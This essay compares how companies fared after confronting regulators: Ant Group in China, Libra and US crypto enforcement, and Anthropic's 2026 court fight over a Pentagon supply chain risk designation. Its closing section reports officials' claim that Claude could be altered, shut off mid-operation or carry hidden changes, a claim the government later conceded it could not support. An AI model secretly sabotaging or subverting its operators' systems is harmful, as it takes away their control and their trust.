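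Zhang's model is less useful for predicting when regulation will turn from lax to severe. The crisis that set off this campaign was largely the speech itself, since Ant had not collapsed or defrauded anyone. In Project Syndicate's *China's Regulatory War on Ant*, Zhang wrote that the speech appeared to be "an unforeseeable random event" but that Ant's failure to list was "inevitable". Both can be true if the speech only opened a policy window, but then the model cannot predict how long Ant would otherwise have been safe. It might have been years, since the government was still recommending tolerance in May 2020. Zhang also developed the model knowing about this episode, and almost any switch from lax to severe regulation would fit it.

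The companies also kept some of their influence. The draft antitrust rules of November 2020 would have let officials skip the difficult step of defining a market in some cases, but the final version dropped this provision and gave firms more ways to defend themselves. Zhang later judged in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the crackdown had produced few positive results, if any, and seemed to have strengthened the established companies.

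### Founders who gave no such speech

DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 with little fanfare. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a security investigation, surprising American investors just before a holiday weekend (Chandler and Barrett, 2021, *Will Beijing’s crackdown on Didi sour global investors on China tech stocks?*). App stores then had to remove its app. DW reported that DiDi lost $17 billion in market value in a week. In July 2022 the regulator fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for illegally collecting users' data and other offences, and also fined two executives.

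DiDi's founder, Cheng Wei, had not criticised anybody in public, but the Wall Street Journal reported that regulators had suggested delaying the listing and that DiDi went ahead. If this is right, DiDi's offence was defying regulators in private. Both DiDi and Ant were also selling shares to the public, which gave officials who had doubts about the companies a date by which to act in Ant's case and a reason to act just afterwards in DiDi's.

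Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is the closest match to Alibaba in size. Its founder Pony Ma, no relation to Jack, avoided controversy and preferred to submit proposals to the national legislature, more than 50 in a decade by Zhang's count. The China Project had suggested in November 2020 that if officials were worried about Ant's financial power, Tencent should expect scrutiny too. In April 2021 regulators summoned Tencent and 12 other companies with financial businesses and made similar demands of them. That July the antitrust authority blocked a merger of two game-streaming sites that Tencent backed and ordered it to give up exclusive music rights. In August the government limited children to three hours of online games a week. Tencent escaped a fine on Alibaba's scale, possibly in part because it had avoided public confrontation.

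The crackdown hit private tutoring companies hardest. On 24 July 2021 the Communist Party and the government ordered firms that taught school subjects to children to become non-profit, and barred them from raising money on the stock market. State media justified the order by saying that tutoring costs put pressure on families and contributed to low birth rates, according to The China Project's *Shares plunge as Beijing pushes ahead with new rules*. No tutoring founder had given a speech like Ma's. "Everybody's in the cross-hairs," the analyst Fraser Howie said in Fortune's *China's new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits* (2021). RIETI's *China in Transition* points out that all the companies caught in the campaign were private.

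The main fines suggest how much Ma's speech may have added to the penalties.

| Company | Fine | When | Founder's public criticism beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 18.2 billion yuan | April 2021 | Jack Ma's speech |
| Meituan | 3.4 billion yuan | October 2021 | None before the investigation opened |
| DiDi | 8.0 billion yuan | July 2022 | None |
| Ant | 7.1 billion yuan | July 2023 | Jack Ma's speech |
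| Tenpay (Tencent's payment business) | 3.0 billion yuan | July 2023 | None |

Alibaba's fine was 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales. Meituan, a food-delivery company, paid 3 percent of its 2020 domestic sales for a similar offence, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. Meituan's founder posted an old poem about burning books in May 2021, which investors read as criticism of the government, but the investigation had already begun. DiDi's fine was more than 4 percent of its 2021 revenue. If regulators fined Alibaba more because of Ma's speech, the increase was probably about one percentage point of sales, and even that could reflect how long Alibaba had been pressuring merchants.

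### What happened to share prices

An event study of the Alibaba antitrust case, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), estimated the total abnormal fall in the company's share price (the part not explained by the wider market) at between 8.62 and 18.18 percent. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong found that the shares fell about 15 percent relative to the market index when the investigation began, with an abnormal fall of 8.5 percent over seven days.

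*Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Hong Kong research, covers 2010 to 2022. It reports that when China opened an investigation, the target's rivals gained value. When the investigation ended, the target recovered and other platforms that used similar tactics lost value. Antitrust action by American and European authorities barely moved the shares of American platforms, which the study attributes to differences in how long cases last and how uncertain they are.

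The tutoring companies did worse. *Event Study* (Li, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, estimated that five tutoring firms listed in mainland China had an average abnormal fall of 26.4 percent over the three trading days around the announcement and 18.1 percent over 21 trading days. To rule out a general slump, Li checked other industries over the same three days and found that shares in retailers fell only 2.8 percent and shares in finance companies rose 1.1 percent. According to DW, the three largest tutoring firms listed in the United States lost 65 to 70 percent of their value, not adjusted for the market.

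None of these studies isolates the effect of Ma's speech, because the investigation of Alibaba came two months later, after the suspension and the draft antitrust rules. They do show that investors punished Alibaba no harder than an industry whose founders had provoked nobody. Total losses by September 2021 were also similar for outspoken Alibaba and quiet Tencent. A Reuters tally in NTD's *China Crackdown Wipes Hundreds of Billions Off Top Companies' Values* put them at more than $400 billion for Alibaba since late October 2020 and more than $347 billion for Tencent.

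### Ma's return

Ma gave a rare speech at Ant's twentieth anniversary in December 2024, in which he promoted artificial intelligence (Chen (2024), in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). On 17 February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Pony Ma, in Beijing, and Xi shook his hand. By then Jack Ma had given up control of Ant, and both Ant and Alibaba had paid their fines. The economy was also weak, and Beijing may have rehabilitated him more because it wanted private companies to invest than because it had forgiven him.

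Ant has still not listed. Its valuation fell from 2.1 trillion yuan on the eve of the suspended share sale to 567 billion in 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. In July 2026 Ant International, which runs the group's overseas business, raised about $1.2 billion, the group's first return to the capital markets in six years. Three other Ant units were also looking for outside investors. CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* describes plans to list Ant International in Hong Kong, though a person close to Ant told Caijing it was too early to discuss listings. None of the four units is the Chinese consumer-lending business that the 2020 rules targeted.

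## Cryptocurrency: Libra, Coinbase and US enforcement, 2019–2026

Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency, on 18 June 2019, and politicians in France and the United States objected that same day, before anyone could buy or spend it. Ant Group, by contrast, already had hundreds of millions of customers when Chinese regulators stopped its share sale. In the few years after Libra's announcement, the rest of the cryptocurrency industry insulted American regulators, sued them and spent heavily to replace the regulators' political supporters. By the end of 2025 the regulators had dropped their biggest cases against exchanges, and Congress had passed one of the two laws the industry most wanted.

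### Libra: opposition before a product

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people send to each other using a ledger that many computers maintain together. Most cryptocurrencies swing too much in price to be useful for shopping. The issuer of a stablecoin tries to solve this by holding reserves and promising a steady value. Facebook planned Libra as a stablecoin backed by a basket of currencies. An association in Geneva would run it, with more than two dozen founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and Uber. In their white paper, the founders promised "a simple global currency and financial infrastructure" for billions of people.

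Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said on the day of the announcement that Libra must not become a sovereign currency. Two weeks later five Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by its chair, Maxine Waters, asked Facebook to stop work while Congress held hearings. Their letter, quoted by Digital Trends, said that continuing "risks a new Swiss-based financial system that is too big to fail". According to Vanity Fair's *Congress Calls on an Immediate Moratorium on Zuckerberg’s New Cryptocurrency*, they also said that Libra seemed intended to rival the dollar and American monetary policy. Facebook had never said so, but the phrase "global currency" invited that interpretation. The same day, the Consumer Federation of America (2019) published a letter to Congress raising similar questions about national sovereignty and corporate power. Republicans were worried too,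 according to CryptoSlate's *Members of US Congress demanding Facebook put Libra on hold*. President Trump said Facebook should get a banking charter if it wanted to be a bank.

Facebook took a careful tone after announcing Libra. David Marcus, who ran the project, told Senate and House committees in July that Facebook would not offer Libra until it had satisfied regulators and received their approval, the opposite of Uber's approach. Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, still compared the company to a toddler with a book of matches, and several members raised its record on privacy and elections. In October, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook was "not the ideal messenger right now".

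Senators put the most direct pressure on Facebook's partners. On 8 October 2019 Brown and Brian Schatz wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that if they joined Libra they could expect regulators to scrutinize all their payment business, including the parts unrelated to Libra. All three companies withdrew within three days. PayPal had already left. The letters were not strictly retaliation, because the senators were threatening the companies over a business plan rather than anything they had said, but they did more damage to Libra than the hearings.

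### Libra's effect on European law

European officials moved almost as quickly. Le Maire said in September that France could not authorise Libra on European soil. The EU's economic and financial officials discussed stablecoins on 28 October, and ministers saw a draft statement on 8 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Joint Council and Commission statement on “stablecoins”* (2019). On 5 December ministers approved the final version, which said that no global stablecoin should begin operating in the EU until officials had identified and addressed the risks. These included privacy, tax and money laundering, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019). The statement named no company, but Telecompaper's *EU bars Facebook's Libra and other 'stablecoins' until rules in place* (2019) reported it as a bar on Libra.

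The idea of an EU law on crypto-assets predated Libra. France, Germany and Malta had already introduced national rules, and the EU's financial supervisors had recommended a common approach in January 2019. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, cited their advice when he called for a European framework on the day of the joint statement (Regulation Tomorrow, 2019). Libra made rules for stablecoins urgent. In September 2020 the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands asked for strict rules on them to protect the EU's monetary sovereignty (Agence Europe, 2020). The Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation later that month, and the EU adopted it in 2023.

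One provision fits Facebook's plan closely. The issuer of a token tied to a basket of currencies must stop issuing more of it once people use it for over a million payments a day, worth over €200 million, within a single currency area. If the average payment were €20 (an invented figure), ten million payments a day would reach both limits. Facebook had nearly 400 million monthly users in Europe, so if all of them lived in the euro area, one in 40 making a single payment a day would be enough. Libra might therefore have reached the cap within months, while a start-up could stay under it for years.

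Libra isolates the effect of public posture better than most cases, because the product did not exist and so had hurt nobody. But officials were reacting to what they expected Libra to do as well as to how Facebook promoted it. Circle and Coinbase had launched a dollar stablecoin, USDC, in 2018, and JPMorgan had announced its own coin in February 2019, and neither project faced demands for a moratorium. When PayPal introduced a dollar stablecoin in 2023, Waters said she was deeply concerned, but nobody stopped it. Facebook differed from all these companies in its reach, its reputation and its plan for a new unit of currency, and a more modest white paper would have removed only the last of these differences.

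In April 2020 Libra's organisers dropped the single global currency as their main plan in favour of coins tied to individual currencies, and in December they renamed the project Diem. They moved it to the United States in 2021 and planned to issue a dollar coin through Silvergate, a Californian bank. American officials still would not approve it, and Silvergate bought the project's remaining assets in January 2022 for about $182 million. Marcus claimed in 2024 that the chairman of the Federal Reserve had been ready to allow a limited launch until Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, told him that doing so would be political suicide. Neither of them has confirmed this.

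### When a token is a security

The rest of the American industry's dispute with the government was largely over whether crypto tokens are securities. Companies that sell securities, such as shares and bonds, must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about their business. Exchanges that list securities must also register. If most tokens are securities, most crypto exchanges were operating illegally.

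The test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about the W. J. Howey company, which sold strips of a Florida orange grove together with a contract to tend the trees and share the proceeds. The court held that such an arrangement is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Suppose a start-up sells tokens for $1 each to pay for building a file-storage network, and buyers hope the price will rise once the founders finish it. This sale looks much like Howey's. Five years later the founders have left, nobody controls the network, and a photographer buys the same token to pay for storing pictures. She is not relying on anyone's efforts for a profit, so her purchase looks less like a security.

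Judges disagreed about the cases in between. In July 2023 a New York judge ruled that Ripple, a payments company, had sold its XRP token as a security when it sold directly to institutions but not when it sold to the public on exchanges, because those buyers could not know whose tokens they were getting. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 under President Biden, thought most tokens were plainly securities. Companies replied that he was suing them instead of writing rules they could follow.

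### BitMEX, Binance and Coinbase

Arthur Hayes co-founded BitMEX, an exchange that sold bets on the price of bitcoin to customers who needed only an email address to sign up. Its parent company was registered in the Seychelles. In a public debate in July 2019, Hayes joked that bribing the authorities there cost only a coconut, less than bribing American ones. In October 2020 federal prosecutors charged him and three colleagues with failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and quoted the joke in the indictment.

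Bloomberg reported later in July 2019 that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such bets, was already investigating whether BitMEX had let Americans trade, so the joke probably did not bring in the prosecutors. But they had to prove that the defendants broke the law wilfully, which is easier when a founder boasts of choosing a country because its officials are cheap to bribe. BitMEX paid $100 million in a civil settlement in 2021. Hayes pleaded guilty in 2022 and received six months of home detention.

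Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, was politer in public. It told regulators that it kept Americans off its main site. But the SEC's complaint of June 2023 quoted a 2018 message in which Binance's compliance chief told a colleague that they were running an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States. The message was private, like those in the Uber Files, so it was evidence of conduct and can't have provoked the investigation. That November Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and later served four months in prison, a harsher sentence than Hayes received.

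Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, seems at first to be the clearest case of a company provoking regulators. In 2021 it planned a product called Lend, which would pay 4 percent interest on customers' stablecoins. SEC staff considered Lend a security and formally notified Coinbase that they intended to sue if it launched. On 7 September Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, accused the agency on Twitter of "really sketchy behavior" and of intimidation behind closed doors. Coinbase dropped Lend within two weeks. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

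The order of events doesn't suggest that Armstrong's posts caused the lawsuit. The SEC had threatened action over Lend before he posted, and Gensler had compared the industry to the Wild West in a speech the previous month. The SEC sued Coinbase 21 months after the posts, on different grounds and a day after suing Binance. It also penalised more accommodating companies. BlockFi, which already offered interest accounts like the ones Coinbase was planning, settled for $100 million in February 2022 without a public fight. Coinbase avoided a penalty over Lend by dropping the product before launch.

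Coinbase kept fighting in court. It asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets, sued in April 2023 to force an answer, and in January 2025 persuaded an appeals court that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal. The choice makes sense in terms of Rose's inequality, because a win would have been worth a large part of Coinbase's American business and the SEC was offering few favours that it could withdraw. Coinbase also paid for lawsuits to obtain officials' records. Letters released in December 2024 showed that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had asked banks to pause crypto projects. The letters are evidence of hostility to the product rather than of punishment for a company's criticism.

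### Enforcement and the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, was the crypto founder best at winning over Washington, and he did the industry the most harm. He testified to Congress, supported a bill that would have given the CFTC more power over crypto, and became one of the largest donors in the 2022 elections. FTX went bankrupt that November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. After the collapse, a Vox reporter asked him whether his support for regulation had been "just PR", and he agreed that it had. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

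The SEC's yearly case counts suggest how much FTX mattered. The figures come from Cornerstone Research, an economics consultancy. Its *Enforcement during Gensler administration was considerably higher than during the previous administration* (2025) put the 33 cases of 2024 at 30 percent below the previous year's record, which implies about 47 cases in 2023.

| Year | New SEC crypto cases | Events |
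|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | Gensler takes over in April; Armstrong's posts in September |
| 2022 | 30 | FTX collapses in November |
| 2023 | about 47 | SEC sues Binance and Coinbase in June |
| 2024 | 33 | Trump wins the presidency in November |
| 2025 | 13 | Gensler leaves in January |

FTX failed near the end of 2022. SEC cases rose by 10 that year and by about 17 in 2023. If they had risen by 10 again, there would have been 40 cases in 2023, about seven fewer than there were. Some of the extra cases were against FTX executives. This estimate is rough because it projects a trend from only two points, and the SEC had other reasons to be busier. In May 2022 it announced that it was nearly doubling its crypto unit to 50 people, and that same month the collapse of the TerraUSD stablecoin cost investors tens of billions of dollars.

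FTX's larger effect was probably political. Republicans asked why Gensler had missed the fraud, so he had more to fear from inaction than from bringing another lawsuit. Politicians who had taken Bankman-Fried's donations had reason to distance themselves from the industry. The SEC had formed its view of tokens and begun looking into Coinbase before FTX failed, but the collapse of a company that had been friendly to Washington gave it a much stronger reason to continue than Armstrong's insults had.

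Cornerstone found that half of the 2024 cases came in September and October, just before the election. The SEC usually hurries to finish cases before its financial year ends on 30 September, so the rush may have had little to do with politics.

### Fairshake

In 2023 Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began funding Fairshake, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). The industry spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article hostile to the industry. It spent about $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's Senate primary, and another $40 million in Ohio to unseat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be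 leaving the Senate".

Fairshake's adverts seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Those against Porter attacked her for accepting money from people in the banking, drug and oil businesses. This was a clever answer to the problem Culpepper identified, that business loses power as public attention grows, because legislators knew who was paying for the adverts and why, while voters saw adverts about something else.

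Fairshake claimed a success rate of 91 percent in 2024, but that figure does not show how many elections it swung. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake spreads small sums over races its candidates are already certain to win, which rewards friends and raises its success rate. Brown lost by less than four points while Kamala Harris was losing Ohio by about 11, so the state's politics may well have beaten him, rather than $40 million of adverts. Other senators could not be sure of that, however, so the threat of similar spending could still influence them.

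### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but at a bitcoin conference in July 2024 he promised to fire Gensler on his first day in office. The audience cheered so loudly that he said it again. Gensler left on inauguration day, and Mark Uyeda served as acting chair until Trump's nominee, Paul Atkins, took over in April (Holland & Knight, 2025). Atkins had advised crypto companies.

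The SEC's new leadership adopted the industry's account of what had gone wrong. When it set up a crypto task force in January 2025, it said its predecessors had "relied primarily on enforcement actions to regulate crypto retroactively and reactively" (Gibson Dunn, *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update*, 2025). Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had been making the same complaint since 2021. In February 2025 the SEC replaced its crypto unit with one that had fewer lawyers assigned to crypto. It dropped the Coinbase case on 27 February and the Binance case in May.

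The SEC brought 13 crypto cases in 2025, only eight of them after Gensler left, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*. Penalties fell to $142 million, less than 3 percent of the 2024 total, according to Chernin's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. That comparison exaggerates the change because a single settlement of about $4.5 billion with Terraform Labs, the company behind TerraUSD, made up most of the 2024 total. Enforcement was also falling in general. Debevoise's *SEC’s Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026) noted a significant drop in cases of every kind from a year that already had the fewest in a decade.

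Trump pardoned Hayes, his colleagues and BitMEX in March 2025, and Zhao in October. The White House described Zhao's prosecution as part of a war on cryptocurrency under Biden. By then the Trump family had its own crypto company, World Liberty Financial. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, had used World Liberty's stablecoin to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance. This gave the president's family a financial interest in Binance's success. Zhao's lawyers denied any connection between the deal and the pardon.

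In July Trump signed the Genius Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It allows approved companies to issue stablecoins if they hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and forbids them to pay interest. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) attributes this result to the dozens of crypto-friendly legislators the industry had helped elect in 2024. But because of Libra, Congress also required large public companies whose main business is not finance to get unanimous approval from a committee of three senior officials before issuing a stablecoin.

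### The bill that failed in September 2026

The second law the industry wanted, the Clarity Act, would settle who regulates tokens. The House passed it in July 2025 with the support of 78 Democrats. It would give most of the oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the much larger SEC. Critics quoted in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) said this was a way of escaping scrutiny. Coinbase's vice chair told NPR that the lack of clear oversight was "an abomination".

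Coinbase helped delay the bill. In January 2026, on the eve of a Senate committee vote, Armstrong withdrew his support, partly because the bill limited the rewards companies could pay stablecoin holders. He posted that he would rather have no bill than a bad one. The committee's Republican chairman postponed the vote. The dispute pushed the bill closer to the election campaign, when Democrats had less reason to give Trump a victory.

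Republicans released the final 635-page text of the CLARITY Act on 13 September, with new restrictions on officials' crypto dealings that Trump supported (Ng, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, 2026). Two days later the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to proceed with the bill, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Three of the four Republicans worried about the effect on lending by small banks, and the fourth, according to Davis-Diver, changed his vote for procedural reasons.

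Fifteen months earlier, 18 Democrats had supported the stablecoin law. The Clarity Act was a much broader bill, so its contents explain some of the loss. Davis-Diver puts more weight on the Trump family's crypto dealings, which had made the subject a symbol of corruption, and thinks Democrats had noticed that many of Fairshake's threats were empty.

The November elections proved them right. Crypto groups spent more than $170 million of a roughly $260 million fund (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). About $64 million of that went towards keeping Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. He had lost in 2024, when the industry spent $40 million against him. This time he faced a different opponent, and the national mood now favoured Democrats. Bryan Steil, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat in Wisconsin.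 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that White classes as competitive.

Some progressive candidates had won Democratic primaries after attacking their opponents' crypto ties, so the money had started to attract attention. By then, the AI industry had copied Fairshake's methods.

### Whether combativeness paid

Crypto does not fit well with the view that insulting regulators ruins companies. Its leading companies called the SEC sketchy, sued it and campaigned to remove its supporters from office, and by 2025 they had a friendly SEC and a favorable law. Facebook promised to wait for permission to launch Libra and never launched it. But Coinbase's approach did not win over anyone at Gensler's SEC. The company's opponents there lost their posts after Trump won, and Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, had stayed out of the presidential race.

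Quieter companies benefited too. The SEC closed an investigation of Robinhood, a share-trading app that had added crypto and had not campaigned against the agency, in the same week that it agreed to drop the Coinbase case. It also dropped its case against Binance, which had admitted serious crimes. Coinbase's rudeness therefore gained it little that its competitors did not also receive, although they may have benefited from its donations to Fairshake. Rose's point about free riders applies to campaign spending as much as to lawsuits.

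The industry's most durable gain came from Congress in 2025, with support from both parties. Its gains from its alliance with Trump are easier to undo. The Clarity Act will die if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) thought it unlikely to pass in time, in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. House Democrats are discussing their own version, which would build on proposals by Waters, who signed the Libra letter in 2019. Lang and Price expect them to investigate the industry's ties to Trump. A future SEC chair could also return to Gensler's reading of the law, though the SEC gave up the right to bring the claims in its 2023 lawsuit against Coinbase again.

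## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Unlike Coinbase, which insulted an agency that regulated it, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, fell out with a customer. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude without two restrictions and publicly explained why. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of arrogance. Officials seldom admit that a company has offended them, but Trump and Hegseth did so on social media. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about whether the government was punishing the company for its public statements or excluding it for refusing to sign the military's terms.

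### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the cases, described the background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

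Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), described lethal autonomous warfare as Claude identifying a target, determining that it met the criteria for an attack and launching the strike, all without human involvement. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) Both limits were contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

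In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

The Pentagon was asking only to do what the law allowed, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency can lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been. An analyst might use them to trace a few dozen people, while an AI model could compile a profile of every phone's owner. If each step were lawful, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording would permit the project, but Anthropic's terms would not. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and that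 a mistake could be grave.

The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael later described this offer of some flexibility as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

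### Seven weeks in early 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this was six weeks before he gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The demand therefore did not come from annoyance at anything Amodei said during those weeks.

In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Newspapers cited unnamed people in reports on the negotiations, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails were much politer. On 15 January Amodei wrote to the Pentagon of his "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise, and he repeatedly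 offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his many other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

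In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with it.

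Several agencies cut off Claude that day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the analysis behind it, emailed Anthropic about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dated the order to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

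### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried that enemies could tamper with military computer systems through their suppliers. It defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. In her first order in the case, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

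The designation bars a company from supplying anything, directly or as a subcontractor, for those systems, which include intelligence, command and weapons systems. The designation does not let the defence secretary ban the company from other agencies, or tell contractors whom they may deal with in the rest of their business. Hegseth's post went much further. Lin gave the example of a firm that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot. The firm could still sell to the military under the 2010 law, but not under the post.

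Hegseth also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, and lets an agency exclude a supplier's information technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. Challenges under this law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March.

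By then over 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the designation. The company estimated that the measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Rose's explanation of why companies hesitate to sue their regulators hardly applied, because the government had already withdrawn the favours that Anthropic might have feared losing, and the company had a great deal to gain by winning.

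### Judge Lin's evidence of retaliation

Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Under the First Amendment, the company had to show its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving it would have taken them anyway. Government lawyers argued that if Anthropic had refused the contract term "without making any public statements", the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk. Nearly every claim about the effects of public posture depends on whether the state would have acted the same way without it, and governments rarely have to defend their answer in court.

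Lin did not believe it, partly because of what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael explained how a manageable business negotiation had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, asked for its approval role, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally, through its leadership, questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

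Lin concluded that Anthropic's risk level had risen mainly because of its publicity. That goes slightly beyond the memo, where Michael listed the contract terms first and the press third. He left little doubt that publicity counted against Anthropic, but he did not make clear that it was the main reason.

The timing also looked suspicious. Lin found no discussion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the record until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, provided it instead. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he listed none in his letters.

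Lin then compared the government's stated fears with its behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he called it a danger. The day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defending computer systems, and within ten days Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. Anthropic still had not relaxed either of its two limits. Officials seem to have warmed to the company because they wanted its product, which suggests that they did not fear sabotage very much.

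The technical case weakened as well. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. A week later Michael discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was lost trust, which officials said resulted from the company's hostile public statements and its questions about military uses of Claude.

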